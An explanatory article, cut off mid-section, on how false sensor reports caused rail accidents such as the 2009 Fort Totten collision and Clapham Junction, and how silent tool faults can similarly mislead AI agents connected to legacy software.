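# Adding Automation to Old Systems: Rail Signalling Failures, AI Agents and False Inputs

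## How a train controller or an AI agent learns the state of the world

A railway signalling system decides which trains may move and how fast, based on reports of each train's speed, which stretches of track are occupied, and which way the movable rails at junctions are set. Companies now connect AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, to databases and business programs. These agents depend on reports in much the same way. An agent that issues a refund, for example, has access only to a record of the payment. A false report can therefore cause a wrong action even when the equipment or software that chose the action worked correctly. This problem is unusually well documented on railways because accident investigators publish their findings in detail. Several of the best-documented cases involve old equipment that engineers had altered or connected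 to something newer.

### The control loop

Engineers call this kind of arrangement a control loop. A controller, which may be a computer, a person or an AI agent, chooses an action that changes some process, such as the traffic on a line or the temperature in a reactor. Sensors measure the result, and the measurement returns to the controller as feedback for its next choice. The equipment, wiring, software and data feeds on that return path make up the sensing layer.

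A controller uses feedback to update what Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls its process model, and chooses actions based on that model. The process model is the controller's internal picture of the current state of the process, and may be a person's mental model or just a few variables in a computer. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) lists several ways this picture can be wrong. Poor training or flawed software can make it wrong from the start, or the feedback that updates it can be incorrect, missing or late. The controller then picks an action that would suit the state described by its model. For example, a thermostat with its sensor in a cold draught will heat a room that is already warm, and checking the thermostat's logic will not reveal a mistake.

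Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and created hotspots, but the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them. The operators also had no reading of how quickly the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The relief devices worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than they could release it, and the vessel burst. The operators and the plant's designers also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and more temperature sensors would not have corrected that belief.

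### Track circuits and the two directions of failure

On a railway, the most important item in the process model is which stretches of track are empty. The usual instrument for finding out is the track circuit, an electrical circuit that runs through the rails themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, describes the version on Washington's Metrorail in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Metrorail's main lines consist of electrically separate blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long (about 12 to 477 metres), and each block works as follows:

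1. A transmitter at one end of the block feeds an audio-frequency signal into the rails.
2. If the block is empty, the signal travels along the rails to a receiver at the other end.
3. Electronics in a nearby control room check the strength and pattern of the signal that arrives. If both are right, current flows through the coil of a relay, an electromagnetic switch, and lifts its arm. Arm up means the block is empty.
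4. When a train enters, its metal wheels and axles connect one rail to the other and divert the signal away from the receiver. Engineers say that the train "shunts" the circuit.
5. Too little signal now reaches the electronics, the coil loses its current and the arm drops. Arm down means the block is occupied.

The scheme's safety depends on the arm staying up only while current holds it there. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, lists a broken rail, a blown fuse, a loose connection and cable theft among the common causes of failure in *Track circuits explained* (2019). Each of them breaks the circuit, so the relay drops as it would for a train. The trade magazine Rail Engineer therefore points out that a track circuit can prove only that a train is absent, since a fault can also make the track read as "occupied". The designers accepted this ambiguity because a false "occupied"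 reading only delays a train.

Equipment built on this principle is fail-safe. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, defines the term as a design philosophy under which equipment stays in or moves to a safe state after "any expected failure". On a railway, the safe state usually means that trains stop. The definition covers only expected failures, since a designer cannot provide for faults that nobody has thought of.

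A right-side failure is a fault that leaves the protection intact, such as an empty block that shows as occupied. A wrong-side failure is a fault in signalling equipment that leaves traffic less restricted than it should be, according to the entry for *wrong-side failure* (2017) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. The simplest example is an occupied block that shows as empty. Staff find out about right-side failures quickly because trains stop and passengers complain. A wrong-side failure may not disrupt traffic until a second train needs the same track.

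Ordinary conditions can cause wrong-side failures of track circuits. A film of rust on a little-used line, or a paste of crushed leaves, can insulate the wheels from the rails so that the train no longer diverts the current. This happens more with light trains than with heavy ones, which press through the film. Maintenance can also introduce the fault. In wet weather, current leaks from rail to rail through the ballast, the bed of stones under the track, and an empty block may show as occupied. A technician can fix this by feeding more power into the circuit, but Rail Engineer warns that the circuit must be tested again once the track has dried, or it may fail to detect trains. Faults inside the electronics can also keep a relay energised when a train is present, as one did before the 2009 collision near Fort Totten station in Washington.

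When one part of the signalling fails, another part sometimes still provides protection. ERA calls this a protected wrong-side failure. The protection is reliable only if the two parts are independent. A single fault that disables both is a common-cause failure.

### What the signalling does with the report

The relay's position goes first to the interlocking, the logic that lets a signal clear (change from stop to proceed) only when the track and the points ahead are reported safe. Points, called switches in American usage, are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. American documents also use "interlocking" for the junction itself. Before a train may cross a junction, the interlocking requires that the points lie in the right position, that the track circuits on the route show empty and that no conflicting movement has permission to use the same track. Early interlockings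 were mechanical, later ones used relays and modern ones run as software, but all of them apply fixed rules to reported conditions. If a report is false, an interlocking can apply its rules correctly and still clear a signal when the route is unsafe.

Automatic train protection (ATP) uses the result to keep trains apart and hold them to speed limits. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives within those limits: it pulls away, keeps up speed and stops at the right place along the platform. On Metrorail, as the NTSB explains, ATP equipment beside the track sends each train a maximum speed that depends on which blocks ahead show as occupied. ATO then drives at the lowest of that maximum, the speed requested by the timetable system and the speed profile for the next station stop. If a train receives no speed command, its permitted speed defaults to zero, so a lost signal stops the train, as it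 does with a track circuit. Because ATP enforces the limits, many ATO mistakes cause only late trains or rough stops. There is no such protection when ATP has false information about which blocks are occupied, because ATO will drive up to whatever limit ATP allows.

In communications-based train control (CBTC), each train works out its own position and reports it by radio. It measures the distance it has travelled and corrects the figure against fixed reference points on the track. The IEEE standard for CBTC (IEEE, 2025) specifies precise train location that does not depend on track circuits, a continuous two-way data link, and computers on the train and beside the track that carry out automatic train protection (ATP). Automatic train operation (ATO) is optional. Trackside computers use the position reports to send every train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated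 point. The protected zone behind a train can then move with it, an arrangement called moving block, whereas older signalling reserves whole fixed sections. A track circuit detects anything with wheels that conduct well enough, but CBTC relies on trains to report themselves. Trackside equipment must therefore detect any train without working CBTC by other means, such as axle counters, which count the wheels entering and leaving a section.

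How much of the work passes from staff to machinery varies from line to line. ORR's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, uses the five grades of automation in the international standard for automated urban railways:

| Grade | Name | Driving | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | A driver, who also judges the distance to other vehicles by eye | Staff |
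| 1 | Non-automated | A driver, while the system keeps trains apart and partly supervises speed | Staff |
| 2 | Semi-automated | The system, once a person has started the train | Staff watch the track and look after the doors |
| 3 | Driverless | The system, which also guards against obstacles | Staff on board handle emergencies and sometimes the doors |
| 4 | Unattended | The system | The system, with control-centre staff for emergencies |

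*Automated metros*, a guide from the international public transport association UITP, gives a tram in street traffic as an example of grade 0. Grade 2 corresponds to what *CBTC Technology*, from National Academies Press, calls partial automatic operation, in which an attendant presses a start button and the train drives itself to the next stop.

The higher grades of automation also remove the driver's view from the front of the train. A driver sees the track directly, without relying on relays or radio, and ORR notes that drivers notice track defects, failed infrastructure and severe weather in passing. It asks operators of unattended trains to consider other ways of detecting these problems, such as detectors on the train or cameras at critical places, and expects them to work at least as well as a driver.

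### Agents, tools and silent faults

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over a series of steps by calling tools. A tool is any program, database or service that the agent can call to read or change something. The model only produces text, so a layer of ordinary code around it, called the harness, picks out the tool calls in that text, runs them and adds the results to the text the model processes next.

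An AI agent has all the parts of a control loop. The model is the controller, and its tools are both its sensors and its means of acting. Its process model is mostly the accumulated text of its instructions, earlier tool calls and their results. A wrong figure that enters this text stays there for every later step to use, and without a second source, the loop may contain nothing that contradicts it.

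If an agent asks for a customer's records and the service replies "access denied", the error is a loud one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) puts timeouts, tools that have disappeared and renamed parameters in the same class, because each gives the agent an error message. The agent may handle the message badly, but it has evidence that the call failed.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. (An API is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.) The catalogue's documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one filter, so the service ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. If 300 samples meet that condition but only 40 meet both, the agent receives 300, along with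 status code 200, the web's standard code for success. This is called a silent fault because the wrong result is well formed and plausible, and comes with no error message. Dip and colleagues stress that such a reply is consistent with itself, so inspecting it more closely does not help, and only further queries reveal the fault. Other silent faults include an outdated value from a cache, which stores recent answers, and a list with one entry missing.

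The comparison with right-side and wrong-side failures holds only in part. A track relay stays up only while a signal of the right strength and pattern keeps arriving through the rails it monitors. Status code 200 is much weaker evidence, because a server can return it without having applied every condition in the request. Explicit errors also differ from right-side failures. When a relay drops, the signalling holds the next train back, but an agent that gets an "access denied" error may try another route to the data. The error message doesn't put the agent into a safe state, so someone has to build that response into the harness.

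### Why owners automate old systems in place

A new controller on top of an old sensing layer inherits that layer's faults, and the owner can seldom avoid this by replacing everything at once. Leveson observes that once engineers have finished designing a complex system, starting again is almost never practical, and that changes to the finished design are very likely to introduce new problems. A legacy system, meaning an old system still in service, often has missing documentation or parts that nobody makes any more. These problems give the owner reasons to replace it, but they also make it hard to remove safely, because no one can say with confidence what depends on it. A firm that connects an AI agent to a twenty-year-old billing program without changing the program avoids having to work out those dependencies.

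On a metro the trains also have to keep running. According to National Academies Press, most CBTC projects up to the early 2000s were on new lines, but ageing signals have since made existing lines the majority everywhere except Asia, and converting one can take almost a decade. Converting to unattended trains costs more. The association UITP explains in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* that the operator must also replace or heavily modify the trains and fit protection between platform and track. It says the investment can pay for itself within a decade if the operator times the work to the end of the old equipment's life. Signals, trains and platforms rarely wear out in the same year, which helps to explain why unattended lines are still a small share of the total. They made up 1,686 kilometres, or 9 per cent, of the world's metro length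 in 2023, according to a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger reported in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*.

Rail Engineer expects track circuits to remain in use for many years because resignalling a whole network is such a large job. Engineers can lay axle counters over existing track circuits and run the two independently during a changeover, which reduces the risk of interrupting the service. In the National Academies Press survey, every CBTC project on an existing line had kept or added a secondary way of detecting trains. These railways therefore get train positions both from the trains' own radios and from equipment on the ground.

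## Fort Totten, 2009: a track circuit that reported an occupied track as empty

In 2009 the automatic train protection (ATP) on Washington's Metrorail relied on track circuits alone to locate trains and keep them apart. When a circuit near Fort Totten station reported an occupied block as empty, the ATP allowed the next train to enter it. Two Red Line trains collided there at about 4:58 p.m. on 22 June. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The NTSB found that the circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days.

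### The collision

Both trains had six cars and were heading towards the city centre. An earlier equipment fault had congested the line, and train 214 was close behind a train standing at the Fort Totten platform. Metrorail's rules required automatic train operation (ATO) in the rush hour, but train 214's driver was controlling the speed by hand because he did not trust the system to stop in the right place at platforms. ATP allowed him 45 mph, but he was doing about 25 mph (40 km/h) when he entered block B2-304. The block is 738 feet (225 metres) long, and his train was about 450 feet long, at about 75 feet per car, so the whole train could fit inside the block.

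Once the whole of train 214 was on the block, the circuit no longer detected it. Metrorail's equipment sends speed commands only to blocks that show as occupied, so the train received none. Its permitted speed fell to zero and it stopped. The driver attributed the stop to the train ahead.

Train 112, running under ATO, had stopped farther back because of train 214. At 4:57:20 the track ahead of it appeared to be empty, so ATP raised its speed command from zero to 55 mph and the train pulled away automatically. Both responses were correct for the state that the circuit reported. A fail-safe default to a zero speed command had stopped train 214 on a block where the signalling could not detect it.

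Train 112's driver had just told her passengers that there was another train ahead, although she could not yet have seen it. When the speed command came back, she had good reason to think that the other train had left. The line curves at this point, and the full rear of train 214 came into view only when the trains were 470 feet apart. The NTSB calculated that emergency braking at that instant would still have led to a collision at about 24 mph, and that braking three seconds later would have led to one at about 44 mph. She applied the emergency brake, but the damage indicated an impact at 49 mph.

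Investigators who went to the control room at Fort Totten found the relay for B2-304 still raised, which indicates an empty block, even though both wrecked trains were on it.

### How the signal bypassed the rails

The circuit's electronics were plug-in modules in a rack in that control room. General Railway Signal (GRS), which Alstom later acquired, had designed them in the early 1970s. A transmitter module sent the coded audio signal by cable to an impedance bond, a device fixed between the rails. A second bond at the far end of the block returned the signal by cable to a receiver module in the same room. In June 2009, a false version of the signal was reaching the receiver without leaving the building.

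The NTSB traced its path:

1. The power transistors in the transmitter produced parasitic oscillation, meaning unwanted bursts of higher-frequency signal that an amplifier generates on top of the one it is supposed to amplify.
2. The bursts passed through the transistors' heat sink, the metal part that carries heat away from them, and into the equipment rack. The rack and a shared power supply led them to the neighbouring modules.
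3. The amplifier in an adjacent module strengthened them.
4. They entered the receiver's detector, which responded as it would to the genuine signal.
5. When the bursts were strong enough, the receiver energised the relay and the block showed as empty.

The receiver checked the incoming signal's pattern as well as its strength, so a stray signal from an unrelated source would probably have failed. This one passed because the oscillation began only when the audio signal inside the amplifier reached a certain level, so the bursts kept time with the circuit's own code. A correct code proved that the transmitter was working. The designers had also taken it as proof that the signal had travelled through the rails, but the receiver did not test that assumption.

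Engineers knew that this type of amplifier was prone to oscillate. The manufacturer told the NTSB that it had seen continuous oscillation before, but had never known it to affect train detection and considered it harmless. The circuit's designers had made it fail-safe against the faults they expected, which did not include pulsed oscillation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested the modules for it at manufacture or installation. The manufacturer's maintenance schedule would not have revealed it either, because it called for measuring voltage and frequency but not for checking for spurious signals. In 1980 a consultant had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram meant to show how Metrorail trains might collide, but it left out failures inside the train control equipment.

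Transmitter power affected the fault unpredictably, which made it even harder to find. Detection failed at 55 per cent power, the setting on the day of the accident, but worked when investigators raised the power to 60 per cent or lowered it to 30 per cent. On other modules, the oscillation appeared sometimes after an increase and sometimes after a reduction. Technicians therefore could not rely on either raising or lowering the power to prevent the fault, and a good test result at one setting was little guide to the result at another. All of these settings were within the equipment's design range.

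The investigation found two more ways a false signal might reach a receiver. The first was worn, rippled rail, which can cause electrical arcing under a moving train, and the arcing can imitate the coded signal. Metrorail's engineers considered this harmless because it ends when the train stops, but the NTSB wanted a proper safety analysis of any condition that can hide a train. The second was an old telephone system for maintenance staff, whose wires shared junction boxes with the track circuit cables. It had decayed so badly that investigators doubted anyone still needed it. Corrosion had connected its wires to the metal boxes, and the line carried a copy of B2-304's signal, but the copy was too weak to affect the receiver and played no part in the accident.

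### New bonds on old modules

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, was already replacing its GRS circuits in selected places. The circuits had aged, some parts were failing and WMATA could not get spares. Its crews first fitted new impedance bonds from another company, Union Switch & Signal (US&S), and a contractor's crew later replaced the modules in the control room. Between the two visits, each circuit ran with new bonds and old modules.

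A WMATA crew fitted a new transmitter bond at B2-304 on the night of 16 June. The contractor was to replace the modules in the week of 22 June, the week of the accident.

The new bond had a slightly lower resistance than the old one, 132.6 ohms against 140.6. Technicians said they had to increase the transmitter power after about a third of these replacements. At B2-304 they raised it from 30 to 55 per cent before the relay would rise. The circuit then began "bobbing", the staff's word for flickering between empty and occupied when no train is there. The crew changed a circuit card, but the bobbing continued.

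To test whether a circuit can detect trains, technicians connect the two rails with a shunt (a wire or small resistor) that imitates a train's wheels. The crew leader told investigators that her crew had placed a shunt at three points along the block and that the circuit had detected it each time. Investigators could neither confirm nor rule this out from the recorded data, because the bobbing obscured them. When they ran the test after the accident, the circuit detected a shunt at the transmitter end, missed one in the middle and detected one at the receiver end only intermittently. The NTSB concluded that if the crew did use three positions, none was in the middle of the block.

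The crew leader also believed that the circuit had detected the first train of the morning, but the data show that it had not. She reported the bobbing by telephone, and her crew went off duty.

The maintenance control desk opened a work order for B2-304 at 6:50 a.m. on 17 June, and nobody acted on it before the accident. Managers reviewed lists of "incident tickets", and this work order had no ticket attached. Repairs that affected train movements took priority over repairs for bobbing between trains. One supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." In the next five days staff completed 48 other work orders on the system, including 9 for repairs, mostly of faults that prevented the control centre from setting routes.

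A second crew came the day after the installation for a routine quarterly check and did not know about the open work order. They placed one shunt ten feet inside the transmitter end, as their written instructions required. Detection still worked in that part of the block, so the circuit passed. The crew also saw the bobbing, but it stopped while they were looking into it. They recorded it in the control room's logbook but did not report it to the maintenance desk.

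Bobbing is a right-side failure, but at B2-304 it was also the only visible sign that the circuit had become dangerous. About nine minutes before the first train on 17 June, the relay began to stay up for minutes at a time instead of a few seconds, so anyone watching it would have thought the circuit was settling down.

The NTSB had strong evidence for rejecting several technicians' view that the mixture of old and new parts was to blame. Alstom had written to its customers in 2004 to advise against combining its equipment with other manufacturers' components, and the company's manager had asked for the letter to mention track circuits because of WMATA's plans. But in tests, the oscillation persisted when engineers replaced the new bonds with a simulated load. Many circuits built entirely from GRS parts oscillated in the same way. The NTSB also found no loss of detection in 26 circuits that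 combined GRS modules with high-current US&S bonds.

The history of another circuit near Fort Totten, B1-245, supports the same conclusion. It began failing to detect trains after a crew replaced a bond in December 2007. Over the next 16 months, technicians changed the power, put the original bond back, replaced the bond at the other end and then fitted new bonds at both ends, but recorded data show that the failures continued throughout. They ended in August 2009, when WMATA replaced the old modules.

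The upgrade still contributed to the failure, because the new bond required higher power, which brought out a fault already in the modules. There is no sign that B2-304 had been failing to detect trains immediately before that night. Replacing one part of a legacy system can therefore expose a defect in a part that nobody has touched. The crew that replaced the bond had no instructions that would have led them to look for the fault in the modules.

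### Five days of missing trains

The Red Line's usual timetable had 253 trains a day in this direction from Monday to Thursday, 264 on Fridays and 153 on each weekend day. More than 1,000 trains must therefore have crossed B2-304 between the morning of 17 June and the accident, and the circuit failed to detect almost all of them.

Each train lost its speed command on the block, began to slow and coasted onto the next block, where a working circuit detected it and the command came back. To a driver, this was a brief slowdown, which was common in traffic. The NTSB found no record that any driver reported it. For the fault to cause an accident, a train also had to be slow enough to stop entirely within the block. Train 214 was that slow because of the congestion, and perhaps because its driver was anticipating a stop. A train under ATO could also have entered slowly behind a queue, so his choice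 to drive manually contributed to where the train stopped but did not affect whether the circuit could detect it.

During this time, a computer at the control centre collected the occupancy data once a second. The data contained evidence of the fault, since trains kept disappearing at one block and reappearing at the next. But ATP calculated speed commands only from current occupancies, so a train that had just been on one block and had not arrived at another did not affect them.

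The software behind the control centre's screens compared neighbouring blocks. It raised one kind of alarm when a block showed as empty although a train seemed to be on it, and another when a block showed as occupied on its own. Every week it produced about 3,000 of the first kind and 5,000 of the second, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of Metrorail's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. WMATA had classed both kinds as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that staff left alone for 60 seconds.

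Bobbing circuits also created "ghost" trains on the screens. To clear them, the software deleted any train whose occupancies had all vanished and had not returned within 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It removed more than 1,000 ghosts a week. The rule did not distinguish ghosts from real trains that had stopped on a faulty circuit.

The NTSB reconstructed the screen for the last minute before the collision:

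| Time | What the screen showed | Where the trains were |
|---|---|---|
| 4:57:02 | Train 214 on B2-304 and the block behind it | Train 214 was moving onto B2-304 |
| 4:57:19 | Train 214 on the block behind, and B2-304 empty with no fault marked | Train 214 had stopped inside B2-304 |
| 4:57:39 | No train 214, and train 112 several blocks ahead of its true position | Train 214 had not moved, and train 112 was accelerating towards it |
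| 4:58:10 | Train 112 alone, with every circuit marked as normal | The trains had collided |

The investigators concluded that control-centre staff could not have been expected to notice the danger or warn either driver. Staff who see thousands of track-circuit alarms a week learn to disregard them, and these alarms disappeared by themselves. WMATA's settings were a reasonable way to keep the screens readable, but they also removed the only warning the system could give.

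### Rosslyn, 2005

Almost the same event had happened on Metrorail four years earlier. On 7 June 2005 a routing mistake caused trains to queue in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. One train stopped on a 900-foot circuit called C2-111, which failed to detect it. The next train, under ATO, kept its speed command. Its driver saw the train ahead, realised that his own was not slowing and stopped it by hand about 50 feet short. When the queue moved up, his train stopped on C2-111, which did not detect it either. The driver of the train behind used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet away.

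Engineers learned of this largely by luck. About an hour and a half later, one of them was discussing another fault with the maintenance desk when he overheard someone mention an emergency stop in the tunnel. He asked for the data, and three engineers established that C2-111 had stopped detecting a train in the middle of the block. They immediately limited the section to one train at a time.

They did not find the cause. The most likely explanation seemed to be an electrical fault between two cables that ran side by side for about 3,100 feet, which would have let the signal pass from transmitter to receiver without entering the rails. When they cut a tie holding the cables together, the circuit started to detect trains again, so they could not test this explanation further. WMATA replaced every component of the circuit.

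One engineer kept the old modules in his office. He had seen noise on the peaks of their signal, but his spectrum analyser only measured up to 100 kilohertz, too low to show the oscillation. In August 2009 investigators tested the same modules and found oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. WMATA also checked its records for C2-111. The surviving data, which began in October 1988, showed the circuit intermittently failing to detect trains from the start. So for more than 16 years, only chance had kept a train from stopping there with another close behind.

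In 2005 the engineers were right that the signal was bypassing the rails, but wrong about the route. They also learned that, whatever the cause, a bad circuit could detect a shunt at either end and still miss a train in the middle. On 19 June 2005 WMATA issued a bulletin that required technicians to place a shunt in the middle of the block as well as at the transmitter end. A second bulletin, in October 2006, required them to place a shunt at three positions after fitting a US&S bond on a GRS circuit.

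According to the NTSB, that test would have revealed the fault in B2-304 on the night of the installation or the following day. But none of the five technicians investigators interviewed knew of the 2005 bulletin, although all had been working in train control when it came out. Their supervisor knew of the 2006 bulletin but thought it applied only to high-current bonds. The 1982 maintenance instruction still specified a single shunt, and the form for recording results had boxes for the transmitter and receiver ends but none for a test in the middle. WMATA required staff to sign for new bulletins but kept the signatures for only two years, so it could not establish who had received them.

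### The three-second rule

The Rosslyn engineers also wrote a program, which WMATA calls the loss-of-shunt tool, to search the stored occupancy data for lost trains. When a train enters a new block, its rear cars are still on the old one, so the old block should keep showing as occupied until the last car has left. The tool flags any block that turns empty less than three seconds after the next block turns occupied.

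The three-second figure is based on the shortest train and the highest speed. A four-car train is about 4 × 75 = 300 feet long. At the Red Line's speed limit of 59 mph, or about 86.5 feet per second, it takes about 3.5 seconds to clear the boundary, and no train on the line should clear it faster.

| Train | Speed | Time for the whole train to cross a block boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cars, 300 feet | 59 mph | 3.5 seconds |
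| 4 cars, 300 feet | 68 mph | 3.0 seconds |
| 6 cars, 450 feet | 59 mph | 5.2 seconds |
| 6 cars, 450 feet | 25 mph | 12.3 seconds |

The rule is an invariant, a relation that must hold whenever the system works correctly, so a breach proves a fault somewhere. Checking it requires no knowledge of oscillation, cables or rippled rail. At Fort Totten the breach was large, because B2-304 reported its track as empty before the train had reached the next block.

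The tool can miss detection failures. A six-car train at 25 mph takes more than 12 seconds to cross a boundary, so if the circuit loses it after eight seconds, detection has failed but the tool raises no flag. After the accident, WMATA began work on a version that accounts for each train's length, the lengths of the blocks and the train's possible acceleration, which allows a much tighter test. It was also meant to ignore ghost trains and produce fewer false alarms.

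WMATA had made poor use of the tool it already had. The engineers ran it weekly at first. After about a year they handed it to the maintenance department and advised running it once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Managers said the department was doing this, and some said it was running the tool weekly, but WMATA could produce no records of it. Even monthly runs could have missed a fault that lasted five days. A daily run would very likely have flagged B2-304 on the first day, when it began to lose nearly every train.

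After the accident, WMATA changed to running the tool twice a day and had engineers review the results seven days a week. But the tool works on stored data, so it can report a lost train only after the circuit has lost it. In July 2009 the NTSB had asked for a real-time check of occupancy data that would raise an alert and stop or slow trains. In November WMATA began experimental work on an automatic warning system designed to detect a lost train within minutes and e-mail an engineer. WMATA was considering whether to let the alarm cut off speed commands directly, which would require extensive design and testing.

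### How many other circuits had the fault

WMATA's engineers first tested 96 circuits that the tool had flagged or that shared a control room with a flagged circuit. In 20 of them, oscillation was passing from transmitter to receiver, as it had at Fort Totten. Between late October and the end of December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits across the network with an oscilloscope, which displays the shape of a signal.

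| Circuits | Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Oscillation in the transmitter module only | The amplifier was misbehaving, but no false signal was reaching the receiver |
| 82 more | Oscillation in both transmitter and receiver modules | A false signal was getting through to the receiver, as at Fort Totten |
| 8 of these 82 | A false signal above 400 millivolts | By WMATA's own threshold, strong enough to require correction |

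About one circuit in five had some form of the defect, and about one in 180 had it at a strength that WMATA thought dangerous. For the eight, technicians adjusted the transmitter power. This is weak reassurance because an ordinary change of power had triggered the fault at B2-304, and the remaining 74 circuits would stay below the threshold only as long as nothing about them changed.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA's general manager, the NTSB called the risk unacceptable and asked WMATA to permanently remove every GRS module of that generation. It also objected that the new oscilloscope test had no fixed schedule, so a circuit could develop the fault after passing and keep operating for some time before anyone checked it again.

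### What BART did about the same problem

ENR's *Deadly D.C. Rail Crash Spurs NTSB To Call for System Safety Redundancy* reports that WMATA first responded to the request for a real-time check by saying that "there are currently no systems available commercially" that could give such alerts, and that one would have to be invented. IEEE Spectrum's *National Transportation Safety Board Issues Urgent DC Metro Safety Recommendation* cites a Washington Post report that BART, the San Francisco area's metro, already had such a system and was very similar to Metrorail in design.

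BART's version was almost 30 years old by then. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 91846* (1980) gives its history. In tests shortly before the opening in 1972, the track circuits did not always detect single unpowered cars or two-car trains. BART opened anyway, with staff instead of the automatic system keeping trains apart. A supervisor at each station held a train until colleagues down the line confirmed that the one ahead had moved on. The rule kept trains two stations apart because some had run through stations where they should have stopped.

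A central computer later took over from the supervisors. It identified every train and stored its last known position. If a circuit stopped detecting a train, the computer kept it recorded there until it reappeared or must logically have left the area. The computer released a train from a platform only when the whole track to the next platform was clear. BART ran its entire network this way from September 1974.

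This was safe but slow. Trains could run no closer than about seven minutes apart, even in the rush hour, which limited the busiest section to ten an hour. The main computer and its backup both failed several times a year, and every train then had to wait at the next station. A broken-down train with no passengers still had to stop at every platform on its way to a siding, delaying every train behind it.

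In 1980 the California Public Utilities Commission let BART replace this arrangement with its original train control plus a new safeguard, the sequential occupancy release system. Hewlett-Packard engineers had conceived the system, and the manufacturer Westinghouse and BART staff designed and installed it. Once a block has detected a train, the system keeps that block marked as occupied until the train is detected farther along in the proper sequence, even if the block's own circuit stops detecting the train. The commission expected the change to cut the interval between trains almost by half, and it required a monitoring programme to record any malfunctions.

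This kind of logic would probably have prevented the Fort Totten collision. Train 214 never reached the block beyond B2-304, so B2-304 would still have counted as occupied and train 112 would have kept its zero speed command. Both this safeguard and WMATA's three-second rule rely on the fact that a train must enter the next block to leave the one it is in. BART checked this before letting the following train move, whereas WMATA checked it in stored data, if at all.

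The protection makes some trains late, because a false "occupied" reading can hold up traffic longer when the system requires positive evidence before it clears the block. A network with Metrorail's 5,000 such alarms a week would have had to repair its worst circuits first. BART's passengers have noticed such delays. BART's *Brief stops between Glen Park, 24th St* tells riders that if a trackside computer cannot determine whether a train is in its section, it shows the section as occupied until it can independently verify that the track is clear.

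BART was still using its old train control system in 2025. An unsuccessful grant application quoted by Richmondside (2025) called it "obsolete, with limited access to spare parts". The system cannot detect where a train is within a block, so it sometimes leaves an entire block empty between two trains.

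## Clapham Junction, Waterloo and Balasore: wiring changed during upgrades

At Fort Totten, renewal work triggered a defect in modules the crew had not touched. In three other accidents, at Clapham Junction in 1988, London Waterloo in 2017 and Balasore in India in 2023, the altered wiring itself produced the false report.

### Clapham Junction: an old wire left in place

In the 1980s most of the signal wiring around London Waterloo dated from 1936 and had aged badly. British Rail was replacing it in stages and made the new connections at weekends, when it could close the line. On Sunday 27 November 1988 a senior technician in the relay room at Clapham Junction connected the circuit for a new signal, WF138. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry, traced what happened to that circuit.

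WF138 was an automatic signal, which trains operated through the track circuits without a signaller. Two track circuits, DL and then DM, covered the line beyond it. The new design fed the signal through a contact on each circuit's relay, in series, so a train on either DL or DM would cut the current and turn the signal red. In the old design, a wire ran straight from relay DM to a fuse. The technician had to connect new wires that routed the current between relay DM and the fuse through relay DL, and disconnect the old wire at both ends.

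He left the old wire attached at the fuse. At the relay, he took it off its terminal but did not cut it back, tape the bare end or tie it out of the way. Two weeks later, on 11 December, he replaced the neighbouring relay. This disturbed the wires, and the old one moved back against its terminal, so current could now reach the signal without passing through relay DL.

Relay DL still detected trains, and the display in the signal box still showed them correctly. But the condition for a proceed signal had changed from "DL and DM are both empty" to "DM is empty". After a train passed WF138, the signal stayed at green or yellow until the train reached DM.

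On the morning of 12 December, 28 trains passed WF138 and no driver saw a reason to report it. The next train, from Basingstoke, was following more closely. The train ahead reached DM when the Basingstoke driver was about 30 yards from the signal, and he saw it change from green to red. The rules required him to stop and report that he had passed a red signal, so he stopped at the next signal, with his train on DL, where WF138 could not protect it. He telephoned the signaller, whose display showed nothing wrong.

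At about 8:10 a.m. a crowded train from the south coast passed signal WF138, which was showing proceed, came round a curve and hit the Basingstoke train at about 35 mph. It then struck an empty train travelling the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured, 69 of them seriously. WF138 then showed yellow to a fourth train, whose driver stopped 60 yards from the wreckage.

### Waterloo: a link between two circuits

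*Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a false indication about a set of points. In August 2017 Network Rail had closed part of the station to lengthen platforms. The points, numbered 1524, had three pairs of movable ends, A, B and C, which were meant to swing together between a "normal" and a "reverse" position. Detectors on the track closed a circuit when the ends were locked in position. The interlocking had one set of detection relays for A and B and another for C, and both sets had to confirm the position before a signal could clear.

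A contractor had built a test desk to test the altered signalling without moving real equipment. Its switches fed simulated positions into the interlocking. When the desk was connected in August 2016, one circuit ran through all three ends and fed both sets of relays. In June 2017 engineers split that circuit to meet modern standards, so that A and B fed one set and C fed the other. Nobody updated the desk, which could now simulate only A and B.

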